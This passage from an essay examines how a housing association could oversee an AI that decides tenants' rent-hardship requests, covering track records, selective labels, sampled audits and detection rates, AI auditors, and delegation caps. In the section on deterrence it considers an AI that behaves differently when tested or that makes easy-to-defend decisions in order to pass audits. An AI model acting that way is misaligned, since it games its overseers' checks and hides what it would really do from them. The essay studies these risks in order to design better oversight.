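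McGrath was writing about a problem for philosophers who believe in moral facts, but the problem also has a practical consequence for an overseer. If the manager scores each decision by whether she agrees with it, the track record measures how often the AI agrees with her. It can then show that the AI is as good as she is, but never that it is better, because she will count each disagreement as the AI's mistake, even if the AI noticed something she missed.

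A single medical ethicist trained an early system called MedEthEx by responding to cases such as a patient refusing treatment, and the system worked out a procedure that reproduced her answers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the system could only approximate what that ethicist would advise. It needed one answer for every training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, as medical ethicists often do. A record scored by a panel would depend less on one person's views, but the panel would have to decide how to score cases that split its members.

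Defenders of track records can reply that some cases are clear. Nearly everyone would agree that a landlord should not refuse two weeks' grace to a reliable tenant whose child has just died. Nobody needs a theory of ethics to see that an AI that gets several such cases wrong is unfit for the job. But clear cases are better for ruling an AI out than for proving it good. The association wants moral discretion for difficult requests, and success on easy ones is only weak evidence of how an AI will handle them. A model's training data may also have included many discussions of easy cases.

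The association could also ask tenants a year later whether they now think the decision was fair. Tenants rather than management would then score the decisions, and they might raise problems nobody in the office had considered. But people tend to approve of decisions that gave them what they wanted. The tenant with the doorstep loan might be grateful for eight weeks' grace that pushed her further into debt. Evicted tenants would be the hardest to find, and the survey would leave out neighbours whose repairs the association postponed because of unpaid rent.

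The most useful reply is that moral decisions depend heavily on checkable facts. Much of the disagreement about offering the tenant £40 instalments is about whether she will borrow again to pay them. The AI could record a forecast with each decision, such as a 70 percent chance that she will take out another loan, and the association could later check whether about 70 percent of tenants given that forecast did so. It would learn whether the AI understands tenants' lives, which is a large part of local judgment. The forecasts would not show how much unpaid rent the association should tolerate to prevent one eviction. McGrath's problem still applies to that question, and management has to take responsibility for the answer.

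### Tenants who never got the chance to pay

Even repayment, the easiest outcome to score, is missing for many tenants. When the AI grants extra time, the ledger eventually shows whether the tenant paid. When it refuses, nobody learns whether she would have paid with more time. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

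Invented figures show how badly this can distort a record. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 tenants would repay if they had more time. A lenient AI grants 9,000 requests, and 7,800 of those tenants repay, a success rate of 87 percent. A strict AI grants only the 5,000 safest requests, and 4,900 repay, a success rate of 98 percent. If the association chose by success rate, it would pick the strict AI, which did more harm because it refused 3,100 tenants who would have repaid, while the lenient one refused only 200.

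Outcomes after a refusal can be misleading too, because the refusal may have helped cause them. If a refused tenant loses her home and leaves her debt unpaid, the refusal will look wise, but she may have stopped paying because the threat of eviction led her to take out a loan, or because she had to move away from her job. As with the asthmatic patients, the association has figures for what happened under one kind of treatment but needs to know what would have happened under another.

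Differences between human officers can provide some of the missing evidence. If requests reach officers more or less at random and one officer is more lenient than another, the lenient officer's extra grants show how tenants fare when they are granted requests the stricter officer would have refused. An association that replaces all its officers with one model loses this comparison.

The association can estimate how refused tenants would have fared by overruling the AI at random. Suppose the AI refuses 3,000 requests and the association grants 100 of them, chosen by lottery. If 60 of those tenants repay, it can estimate that about 60 percent of all refused tenants would have repaid, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The cost is some unpaid rent. Randomly refusing tenants whom the AI would have helped would also produce information, but it would be indefensible, so the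 association must find other ways to check whether the AI is too lenient. The lottery also measures only repayment, and would count a tenant who repaid by skipping meals as a success.

### Why good ratings are not good judgment

Researchers have tried to avoid the problem of outcomes by asking people to rate an AI's moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o against Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken it. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the AI's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

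Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, found something similar with the still older GPT-4. Their readers were business students, people recruited online, and a small panel of academics and clergy. Without knowing who wrote the two pieces of advice, these readers preferred the AI's 57 percent of the time. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but there were too few of them for this to mean much.

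In a second experiment, participants who had not yet seen any advice said they preferred to get it from a human expert 73 percent of the time. The figure was 53 percent among those who read both answers with their sources labelled. Reading good answers seems to overcome much of people's distrust, which is welcome if the advice is right but could also lead them to follow bad advice that sounds right.

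Ratings can't distinguish those possibilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that a rater reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about long and earnestly. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers who compared GPT-4 with Appiah, conceded in the same article that it's hard to separate the appeal of a model's advice from how persuasively it is written.

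Style may explain some of the results. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to rate moral explanations without telling them which were by GPT-4 and which were by people, and the raters thought GPT-4's were better. But the human explanations came from undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the difference in ratings to language. Meincke and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's answers to imitate. This makes style a less likely explanation for their result, but it doesn't show that the readers' preferences were correct.

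Close agreement with public opinion can also hide consistent errors. Researchers led by Matthew Grizzard compared two older OpenAI models' predictions with 940 people's ratings of 60 situations. The two rose and fell together, but according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they differed clearly on 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good actions higher than people did and bad actions lower. An AI with that tendency could rank tenants' requests in a sensible order and still judge the lowest-ranked ones far too harshly.

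Satisfaction scores from the association's tenants or approval from its staff would have the same weaknesses, and would also reward an AI for learning to please the people who give them.

### Testing whether the AI responds to the right things

The alternative is to test what the AI's decisions depend on. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are appropriate, and it is competent if it gives those answers because of morally relevant considerations. They argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. A track record can't provide that evidence for new kinds of cases.

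Haas and colleagues identify several obstacles to testing for moral competence. A model may imitate moral reasoning it has read, so testers need unfamiliar cases. Models can also be brittle. Philosopher Joshua May and his co-authors on the paper describe research in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or open-ended, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a magazine at May's university. In an older experiment, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. People in different cultures also disagree about some moral questions, and Haas and colleagues don't think a better test will solve that. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might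 be.

Many existing tests make the task too easy. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that researchers have mostly checked whether models match human judgments. In the first version of *Discerning What Matters* (June 2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models generally did better than ordinary people on standard moral scenarios, which point out the important facts. When the researchers buried those facts among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people. Those models are now old, but a hardship letter, with the line about the lender near the end, is much more like the second kind of test.

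The association could run a similar test with its own letters. It would take the letter from the tenant with the doorstep loan, delete the sentence about the lender and see whether the decision changes, as it should. Then it would restore the sentence and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the tenant's name, her spelling or the day she wrote. A few hundred such pairs of letters would show whether the AI is harsher with people who write poor English. The association could repeat the test on every new version before any tenant depended on it, without waiting a year for results.

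Staff would still have to agree on which changes should matter. Some might think a gambling debt deserves less patience than a vet's bill, and others that the AI should treat the two alike. The association would have to settle that before it could mark either answer wrong. It could then give the AI more freedom with the types of request where the AI's test results and track record were both good.

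## What can overseers learn from auditing a sample of decisions?

Unlike a track record, a sampled audit doesn't depend on outcomes, which may arrive a year late or, where the AI refused a tenant, not at all. A housing officer takes a decision the AI made last week, reads the tenant's letter and payment ledger, and judges whether the decision was defensible. The AI still decides all 10,000 cases without prior approval, and staff spend their time reading 300 of them properly.

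The association might run an audit to estimate how often the AI is wrong, to find and correct particular mistakes, or to deter bad decisions. An audit designed for one purpose may work badly for another. Estimating the error rate requires a random sample, but staff will find more mistakes if they check the decisions where they expect them. Deterrence works only if the decision-maker knows about the audit and cares about the results, and it is not obvious that an AI cares about anything.

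### Random cases and suspicious ones

The association's staff could pick cases the way Gujarat's regulator picked factories, by looking where they expect the worst problems. They might read refusals that could lead to eviction, or letters on which a second AI would have decided differently. But if they found many mistakes, they could not tell whether the AI was often wrong or they were just good at guessing where it went wrong.

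Random and targeted samples can give very different failure rates. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising that a project will halve costs, with no caveats. Three AI judges then checked whether five OpenAI models, all now old, had followed OpenAI's Model Spec. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, at least one of the five models failed on 24 percent. In a sample of requests on which the models had disagreed sharply, at least one failed on 82 percent. Even the 24 percent is not an estimate for ordinary use, because a sample represents only the pool it came from, and the researchers designed every request in this pool to be difficult.

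*Auditing Executive Discretion* (Cuellar 2006) describes a programme in which the US Internal Revenue Service audited tax returns chosen almost entirely at random, whereas most tax audits target suspicious returns. The programme's 1988 results led to an estimate that people and companies were failing to pay about 18 percent of the income tax they owed. After the government cancelled the programme, it had no good way to update the figure. Cuellar adds that targeted audits are easier to evade, because people can avoid whatever attracts the auditor's attention.

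The association could read 200 cases chosen at random and another 100 chosen by risk. Only the 200 random cases would support an estimate for all of the AI's decisions. The other 100 could support an estimate for a defined group, such as all refusals of tenants with children, if staff picked them at random from that group.

The random sample should also include requests that the AI granted. Cuellar raises the same issue about officials who freeze the assets of charities they suspect of financing terrorism. An auditor who reviews only the freezes will never find a charity that officials wrongly left alone. Likewise, an audit of only refusals would miss the tenant with the doorstep loan, because the AI granted her request.

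### The chance of finding a mistake

Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong, and *q* the probability that an auditor who reads a wrong decision recognises it. A single random audit finds a mistake only if the decision is wrong and the auditor notices, which has probability *pq*. The probability that *n* audits all find nothing is (1 − *pq*)^*n*, so the probability of finding at least one mistake is:

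1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*

Suppose that 1 percent of the AI's decisions are wrong and staff audit 300 decisions a year. If they recognise every wrong decision they read, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only three in ten, the chance falls to about 59 percent. They would report a clean audit in about two years out of five, even though the AI was making 100 bad decisions a year. They would have to read about 1,000 cases to get back to 95 percent.

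A random audit will probably miss very rare mistakes, however good the auditors are. If 0.01 percent of the year's decisions are wrong, that is one decision, and 300 perfect audits have about a 3 percent chance of finding it. If that mistake would cost a family its home, a random audit is the wrong method. But perhaps only 250 refusals a year could lead to eviction. If staff read all of those, their chance of catching the mistake would be *q*.

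Audits also underestimate the error rate when staff miss wrong decisions. If staff find three wrong decisions in 300, the apparent error rate is 1 percent, and chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. If staff recognise only 30 percent of wrong decisions, the best estimate rises to 3.3 percent and the plausible range is 0.7 to nearly 10 percent, which is too wide for the association to reasonably base a promise to tenants on.

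### Reading fewer cases more closely

By the formula, careful reading can make up for a smaller sample. Auditors who read 100 cases and recognise 90 percent of the wrong ones have the same 59 percent chance of finding a mistake as auditors who read 300 and recognise 30 percent.

Cuellar proposed a similar exchange for decisions that courts barely review, such as turning a traveller away at the border. Courts generally show officials the same deference in every case of a given type, so stricter review of one case would mean stricter review of thousands. Under his proposal, an auditor would instead draw a random sample, investigate each case far more thoroughly than a court would, and publish the results. For example, the auditor would examine how officials had put a file together as well as what was in it.

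He wants the auditor to set a standard in advance, so that auditors do not gradually accept an agency's failings as normal. The standard can come from the law or from the goals officials have publicly stated, and if neither helps, the auditor can write one. It can be broad. For example, the association might count a decision as wrong if no careful officer who had read the whole letter could defend it. This standard doesn't list the acceptable reasons, so the AI would still be free to respond to the particulars of each case.

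Cuellar suggests that 500 to 1,000 cases can give a revealing picture of even a very large number of decisions. If half of all decisions have some fault, the rate found in a sample of 1,000 will usually be within about three percentage points of the true rate, and a sample ten times as large only narrows that margin to one point. Serious failings show up clearly in samples of this size. He cites an audit of 500 tax returns, randomly chosen from cases where the Internal Revenue Service had frozen a refund and the taxpayer had complained. Two-thirds of these taxpayers deserved the full refund, and another 14 percent deserved part of it.

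Cuellar argues for audits but does not test them. He drew on a pilot study of 400 reports by government audit offices and found that they rarely audited discretion in this way. In the basic version of his proposal, publication is the only consequence, so the traveller at the border might gain nothing if an audit found that officials were wrong to turn her away. He considers letting the auditor reverse bad decisions. A landlord has little excuse for not reversing them, since it can simply write to the tenant.

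### Why auditors miss moral mistakes

Moral mistakes are harder for an auditor to recognise than errors in a column of figures, partly because competent people disagree about them. *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, noted that equally competent officials could reach different decisions on a disability claim from the same evidence. The department in charge acknowledged this but did not measure how often it happened.

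Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had three people judge each of 500 short moral scenarios. Pairs of people gave the same verdict 88 percent of the time but agreed much less about reasons. When they explained why an action was wrong by choosing from a list of principles such as harm, honesty and justice, on average only 42 percent of the principles chosen by either person in a pair were chosen by both.

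Two auditors who disagreed on 12 percent of 300 cases would have 36 disputes to settle. If 1 percent of the AI's decisions were wrong, the same sample would contain only about three mistakes. Routine hardship requests are probably clearer than these scenarios, so officers would disagree less often, but their disagreements could still easily outnumber the AI's mistakes.

Auditors may be misled by the AI's own account of a case. If the account leaves out a relevant fact, such as the involvement of a doorstep lender, the auditor may not look for it, and a fluent explanation can make a decision seem better than it is. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of AI decisions in healthcare, cites research in which models' stated moral positions differed from the decisions they then made. An auditor who approves the explanation may therefore be approving reasoning that had little to do with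 the decision.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites a survey's conclusion that people mostly cannot do the checking that oversight policies assign to them. They sometimes trust a system too much or too little, although researchers still dispute how strong these biases are. Laux points out that people who review decisions afterwards, like those who take part in them, can lack competence or have bad incentives. He recommends designing institutions that do not take the overseer's reliability for granted.

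Tiredness probably makes this worse. An officer who has just approved forty decisions in a row will expect the next one to be fine, and the line about the lender is near the end of a long letter.

The association can reduce these problems by having the auditor read the letter and ledger first, then write down which facts matter and what she would do before she looks at the AI's decision and explanation. This takes longer, so she would get through fewer cases, but by the formula the change is worthwhile if it raises *q* enough.

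Overseers can also estimate *q*, the share of bad decisions in the sample that auditors catch. A manager could take 40 old letters, pair each with a decision that senior staff agree is indefensible, and mix them into the sample without telling the auditors which they are. If the auditors catch 12, *q* is about 30 percent, give or take 14 percentage points. Real mistakes are probably less blatant than planted ones, so auditors may catch a smaller share of them.

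Another method is to have two officers read the same cases separately. Suppose one finds six wrong decisions, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The first officer caught half of the second officer's eight, which suggests that she recognises about half of all mistakes. If so, the sample contains about twelve mistakes, two more than the officers found together. This estimate is also optimistic, because some mistakes are hard for everyone to see.

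### Checks that don't need the AI's reasons

An auditor can find some mistakes without following the AI's reasoning, by listing the important facts and checking whether the decision fits them. For example, eight weeks' grace followed by £40 instalments does not suit a tenant who will borrow to pay the instalments, whatever reason the AI gives.

She can also look for similar cases that the AI treated differently. A random sample of 300 will rarely include two very similar letters, so she would search all 10,000 for the closest match to each one she reads. If the AI gave one school cook eight weeks and another three, someone should be able to point to a relevant difference between their cases.

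The third check is to rerun letters with an irrelevant detail changed, which the association could also do with each new version of the model. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 short moral cases and eight models in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories to the cases, and compared the morally relevant features that each model identified before and after. The models often listed a different number of features, but the content stayed much the same. This result is more encouraging than that of Kilov's 2025 test with buried facts.

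The method takes little work because nobody has to decide whether an answer is right. For the same reason, a model would pass if it ignored doorstep loans in every version of a letter. The researchers also measured what the models identified, not what they decided, and an AI can mention the lender and still grant the usual eight weeks.

### Fifteen years of reviews with no effect

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides tens of thousands of appeals a year, mostly about disability compensation. For nearly 15 years, a team of full-time attorneys reviewed 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. The Board chose the drafts at random, so Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, could treat the reviews as an experiment. They compared reviewed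 and unreviewed decisions in records of nearly 600,000 cases.

The team's reviews had no appreciable effect on whether veterans appealed a decision or whether the court above the Board sent it back.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme probably failed by design. The Board used the reviews to calculate an "accuracy rate", which it reported to Congress as between 91 and 95 percent, and every error the team found would have lowered that figure. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), the Board counted errors extremely leniently. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. Veterans presumably appeal against the weakest decisions, and the court can be wrong to send a case back, so this is not the error rate for all decisions. But the gap is too wide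 for the Board's accuracy rate to mean much. The reviewers were skilled, yet *q* was low because the Board's definition of an error excluded so many of them.

David Ames, who used to run the review office and co-wrote the research, said the attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number". In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues say the programme served to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

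If judges wrote more carefully because any draft might go to the review team, the experiment could not have detected it, since reviewed and unreviewed decisions would both have improved. However, the court sent decisions back at a high rate, so there is little reason to think this happened.

The association could have the same problem if the manager who bought the AI also decided what counts as a mistake and reported the total to the board. Tenants' representatives or another landlord could set the standard instead. The association should also look for the causes of the mistakes it finds. In 2023 GAO found that the Board was still checking a random sample of drafts every month but had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors. If staff find that two tenants in a sample were wrongly refused and that both are school workers without pay in August, they can search the other 9,700 cases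 for school workers and correct those too.

### Using a second AI as the auditor

A second AI could read all 10,000 decisions. Kilov and colleagues compare such arrangements to students marking each other's homework. Before trusting the second model, the association would need to know that it identifies what matters morally, which is what the association wants to find out about the first. The association can still measure how often the second model agrees with people.

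Auditors agree fairly often when they apply a clear written standard. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour by AI models, the AI judge agreed with human raters 86.7 percent of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with one another (88.9 percent). *SciIntBench* (2026) covers research integrity, where much of what counts as misconduct is already written down. Its two AI judges made the same decision in 96 percent of more than 20,000 cases, and three people who checked about 1,000 of the responses were unanimous on 88 percent. Agreement was lowest on covertly framed requests.

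Agreement between AI judges drops when the standard leaves more to interpretation. Zhang and colleagues used three AI judges to apply the Model Spec, and pairwise agreement was only about 70 percent, largely because the judges read its principles differently. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about emotionally sensitive conversations. AI judges were reliable on qualities such as tone and empathy, but their judgments on fine ethical distinctions, where people also agreed less, called for more caution.

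Agreement among several AI auditors is only limited evidence that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, found that three AI judges agreed with one another far more than human annotators did, but the pattern they agreed on differed from the people's. Machidon and colleagues found something similar when they gave their 500 scenarios to three leading models of the time. The models matched the majority human verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time and one another 91 percent of the time. The principles they cited were also much more similar to one another's than to people's. If the association's AI overlooks doorstep loans, three more models may well overlook them too.

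An audit can also show whether an AI tends to be stricter or more lenient than people. *The Culture Within* (2026) used AI judges to decide whether models' answers respected a country's documented norms, and compared their decisions with 105 labels from people. In most disagreements, the AI was stricter. One judge caught about 95 percent of the answers that people considered violations, but it also flagged about 21 percent of those that people accepted.

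An AI auditor with those rates would be very useful for finding mistakes. Suppose it read all 10,000 hardship decisions, of which 200 were wrong. It would flag about 190 of the wrong ones and about 2,060 sound ones. If staff then read 300 of the flagged cases, they would find about 25 wrong decisions, compared with about six in a random 300.

It would be much less useful for estimating how many there are. It would flag 22.5 percent of all decisions, although only 2 percent were wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct such figures with a set of cases that people have labelled as well. If *r* is the share of decisions the AI flags, *f* the share of sound decisions it flags by mistake, and *q* the share of wrong decisions it catches, then:

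*r* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for the true error rate gives:

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*q* − *f*)

With *r* at 22.5 percent, *f* at 21 percent and *q* at 95 percent, *p* comes out at 2 percent, the correct figure. But if *f* were really 20 percent, *p* would be 3.3 percent, and if *f* were 22 percent, *p* would be 0.7 percent. To estimate *f* to within one percentage point, people would have to label more than 6,000 sound decisions, and the staff can read only 300. A random sample that people read themselves gives a better estimate of *p* for far less work. The correction may also stop working when the supplier updates the model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors about one model as about another.

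Human readings can improve the AI auditor. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found that AI judges disagreed substantially about whether an AI had revealed too much private information. They agreed more with one another and with the researchers' own careful labels after seeing people's assessments of other responses to the same request. The 300 cases that staff have read could therefore help a second AI check how the next version of the model decides the same letters. OpenAI does something similar when it tests whether its models follow the Model Spec. People label invented answers to each test question as compliant or not, and OpenAI checks that its AI grader reaches the same verdicts using the scoring guide for that question. If it doesn't, someone works out whether the guide, the grader or the human label was wrong.

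Staff should also read some decisions that the AI auditor did not flag. Mistakes that both models overlook can only be there.

### Can an audit deter an AI?

Audits can deter misconduct. In 2003 and 2004 the economist Benjamin Olken ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages about to build roads with government money. Each village normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Some villages, chosen at random by district, learned before construction began that they would certainly be audited. To estimate how much money went missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages, and compared the likely cost with what officials said they had spent.

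*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports that making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Missing spending averaged 24 percent across all the villages. Prosecutions were rare, but auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so officials risked shame in front of their neighbours.

Almost 20 percent of the money was still missing in the villages that were sure of an audit. The auditors mostly found faulty procedure, which doesn't prove theft. Officials in those villages also gave more of the road-building jobs to their relatives, possibly because this was a safer way to profit. The association's 3 percent sample makes an audit about as likely as it was for villages before the experiment, whereas officials changed their behaviour when an audit was certain.

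An AI has no neighbours to face, but the association's audit can still deter the people responsible for it. A supplier that would lose its contract over bad published results has a reason to fix faults, and a manager has a reason not to reduce arrears by quietly telling the AI to refuse more requests. The audit can also change the AI if the supplier trains it on the results, which would work even if the prospect of being caught had no effect on the model. The association could also tell the AI in its instructions that staff will read a sample of its decisions, and test whether this has any effect by running the same few hundred letters with and without that sentence.

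This might not improve the decisions. For the tenant with the doorstep loan, eight weeks' grace is easier to defend than a smaller instalment that she never asked for. If the AI has learned that auditors compare decisions with the form and the policy, it will tend to make the decision that is easier to defend in all 10,000 cases, because it can't know which 300 the staff will read. The audit would then damage local judgment in much the same way as checking every step.

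A different standard could discourage the AI from playing safe. If auditors mark a decision down for overlooking something in the letter, and accept an unusual decision whenever a careful officer could defend it, an AI that expects an audit has reason to read the whole letter. Staff should draw the sample only after the AI has decided, which also gives an AI that behaves differently under test fewer clues that it is being tested. They could also count how often the AI offers tenants something they did not ask for. If that number falls after the audits begin, the AI has probably started to play safe.

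## How wide should the zone of discretion be?

An audit finds mistakes only after the AI has made them. A zone of discretion limits the damage in advance, because the AI has to ask before it does anything outside the zone, such as granting more than eight weeks. Widening the zone lets the AI act on more of what it notices in a letter, but also leaves more room for its mistakes.

From 1977 onwards, Bengt Holmström developed an economic theory of how to strike this balance, in work that includes *On The Theory of Delegation*. In the theory, a principal leaves a decision to an agent who knows more about the case but wants a somewhat different result. She cannot pay the agent for deciding well, so she can only choose a range of permitted actions, from which the agent picks the one it likes best. The association is in much the same position, since money does not motivate an AI. The theory applies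 even if the AI doesn't want anything, as long as its mistakes lean in one direction.

### A limit that beats both extremes

Let *θ* be the right decision in a case, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI can see *θ* and the overseer cannot, but the AI aims at *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. If the AI decides on *a*, the loss is (*a* − *θ*)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

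With full freedom, the AI is always wrong by *b*, so the average squared error is *b*². With no freedom, the overseer does best by fixing every decision at 1/2, and the average squared error, the mean of (1/2 − *θ*)², is 1/12.

Now suppose the overseer sets a cap, *c*. The AI gets its way when *θ* is below *c* − *b*, and each of those cases costs *b*². In all other cases it decides on *c*, and the error is *c* − *θ*. The average cost is therefore:

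*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3

Raising the cap slightly changes this cost at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. With that cap, the cost is:

*b*² − (4/3)*b*³

The formula holds for a bias of up to 1/2. At a bias of 1/2, the cap is also 1/2 and the AI always chooses it, so the overseer might as well set the decision in advance.

In the hardship example, suppose tenants need anything from no extra time to ten weeks, and the AI would give everyone three weeks too many. With ten weeks as the unit, *b* is 0.3 and the best cap is seven weeks. The average squared error is 0.090 with full freedom, 0.083 if everyone gets five weeks, and 0.054 with the cap. The square roots give typical errors of 3.0, 2.9 and 2.3 weeks.

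The cap reduces only the largest extensions. A tenant who needs ten weeks gets seven instead of thirteen. Everyone who needs between four and ten weeks gets seven, which is right on average for that group, though the school kitchen worker who needs eight will be a week short. The cap doesn't affect smaller extensions, so a tenant who needs two weeks still gets five. If the AI were three weeks too strict, the association would need a minimum of three weeks instead of a cap.

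Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, also studied a principal who needs information from someone she cannot pay for it. According to Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, Melumad and Shibano found that a single continuous range remains best as long as the agent's bias doesn't change much from case to case. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, gave general conditions for such a range to be best and showed that these conditions hold when the two parties' aims are close enough. In the standard model, a more biased agent should get less freedom.

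Ball and Gao add that the range of permitted choices should sometimes leave out the middle. If an agent has to work to find out the facts, it may skip the work and choose whatever is usually about right. Banning that middle choice makes the agent worse off if it stays ignorant. The association could in principle forbid extensions of five or six weeks to stop its AI from giving them to everyone without using the letter. But reading takes an AI little effort, and some tenants do need six weeks, so it would do less harm to check whether the AI's decisions change when the letter changes.

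### When the overseer misjudges the bias

The best cap depends on *b*, and a cap based on a wrong guess about *b* can be worse than no cap or a fixed number of weeks for everybody. If the association sets a cap of seven weeks and the AI is only one week too generous, the typical error is 1.2 weeks, compared with 1.0 with no cap. If the AI is five weeks too generous, the same cap gives a typical error of 3.2 weeks, compared with 2.9 if everybody got five weeks.

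Audits can estimate *b* as the average difference between what the AI granted and what the auditing officers would have granted. If the differences typically vary by about two weeks around their average, auditing 200 random cases would estimate that average to within about 0.3 weeks. This estimate is only relative to those officers' own judgment.

Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, showed how a principal can delegate without knowing *b*, provided it is the same in every case. The principal fixes the total and lets the agent divide it among the cases. For example, a school can let a teacher give any grades she likes as long as the class average is 3.0. A lenient teacher and a harsh one will then give the same grades, because they disagree only about the average.

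The association could fix 50,000 weeks of extra time a year for its 10,000 tenants. An AI that wants to give each of them three weeks too many cannot do so, and its best remaining option is to spread the shortfall equally. If there are *N* tenants, tenant *i* needs *θᵢ* and the total is *K*, she gets:

*aᵢ* = *θᵢ* + (*K* − Σ*θᵢ*)/*N*

The bias has disappeared from the formula. If the total matches what tenants need, everybody gets the right amount.

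The drawback is that each tenant's extension now depends on how many others are in trouble. If a large employer closes, the total will be too small and everyone will get less time than they need. An AI that has used most of its weeks by November may have little left for a tenant whose child dies in December. If a landlord gave her that reason for a short extension, she would have good grounds to complain.

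Neither a cap nor a fixed total helps much when the bias varies from tenant to tenant. Suppose the AI gives extensions that are two weeks too long to tenants who write fluently and two weeks too short to tenants who write poor English. If the two groups are the same size, the average bias is zero, and an audit that reported only the average would miss the problem. A cap would shorten some long extensions without lengthening those that were too short, and a fixed total would still let the AI favour fluent writers. The association would find this bias by comparing the groups, or by rerunning letters with only the spelling changed.

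The principal may also have no idea which cases will arise. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such a principal, who wants to limit the error in the worst case. On that measure, no fixed set of options beats the better of the two extremes. For example, the seven-week cap reduces the average error, but a tenant who needs two weeks still gets three too many, and one who needs ten now gets three too few. The largest error is still three weeks, as it was with full freedom.

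Randomly varying the limits does slightly better. In the best design that He and colleagues found, the agent can always take a low default action and may sometimes choose from a higher range whose ends the principal draws at random. With a bias of 0.3, this lowers the worst expected loss only from 0.090 to about 0.081, and the association would have to explain to two identical tenants why a lottery gave them different limits. If the principal knows only the largest bias the agent could have, she should design for that bias. Caution about the AI therefore means giving up some local judgment, even if the AI turns out to be nearly unbiased.

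A deeper problem is that the cost formula treats a week too many the same as a week too few. An extra week of unpaid rent is a small loss to a landlord, but a tenant given one week too few might lose her home. Over 10,000 requests, the seven-week cap lowers the formula's total by 36,000 squared weeks compared with full freedom. If the association decided that one needless eviction was as bad as 5,000 squared weeks, eight extra evictions would outweigh that reduction. The association can't work out that figure from the ledger. For harm of this kind, it makes more sense to keep the decision out of the zone altogether than to look for the width with the best average.

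### Stakes, reversibility, subject and numbers

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, explain why the overseer should divide decisions into types. They prove that leaving every decision to an AI is rational only if its values match the overseer's almost perfectly. Leaving it particular kinds of decision can be rational despite a moderate mismatch, if the AI is accurate enough. People already trust financial advisers with investments despite fees they would rather not pay. The proof assumes perfectly consistent agents, which language models are not, but Herrmann and colleagues argue that full delegation is even harder to justify for real systems.

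The division should depend on risk as well as on what the AI is able to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for the oil company ExxonMobil that rates what an AI can do separately from what it is permitted to do. Capability sets the highest level that can be permitted, and reviewers lower the level if necessary until the risk is acceptable. At the lowest of the five permitted levels, the AI acts only when a person calls on it. At the third, it carries out whole tasks under supervision, and at the fifth, it runs the operation under policy set by people. Zheng and colleagues expect most uses to stay in the lowest three levels.

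*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, likewise treats autonomy as a design choice, but defines its five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. One AI can work at several levels in the same office. The association's staff would be approvers for a refusal that could end in eviction and observers for a two-week extension.

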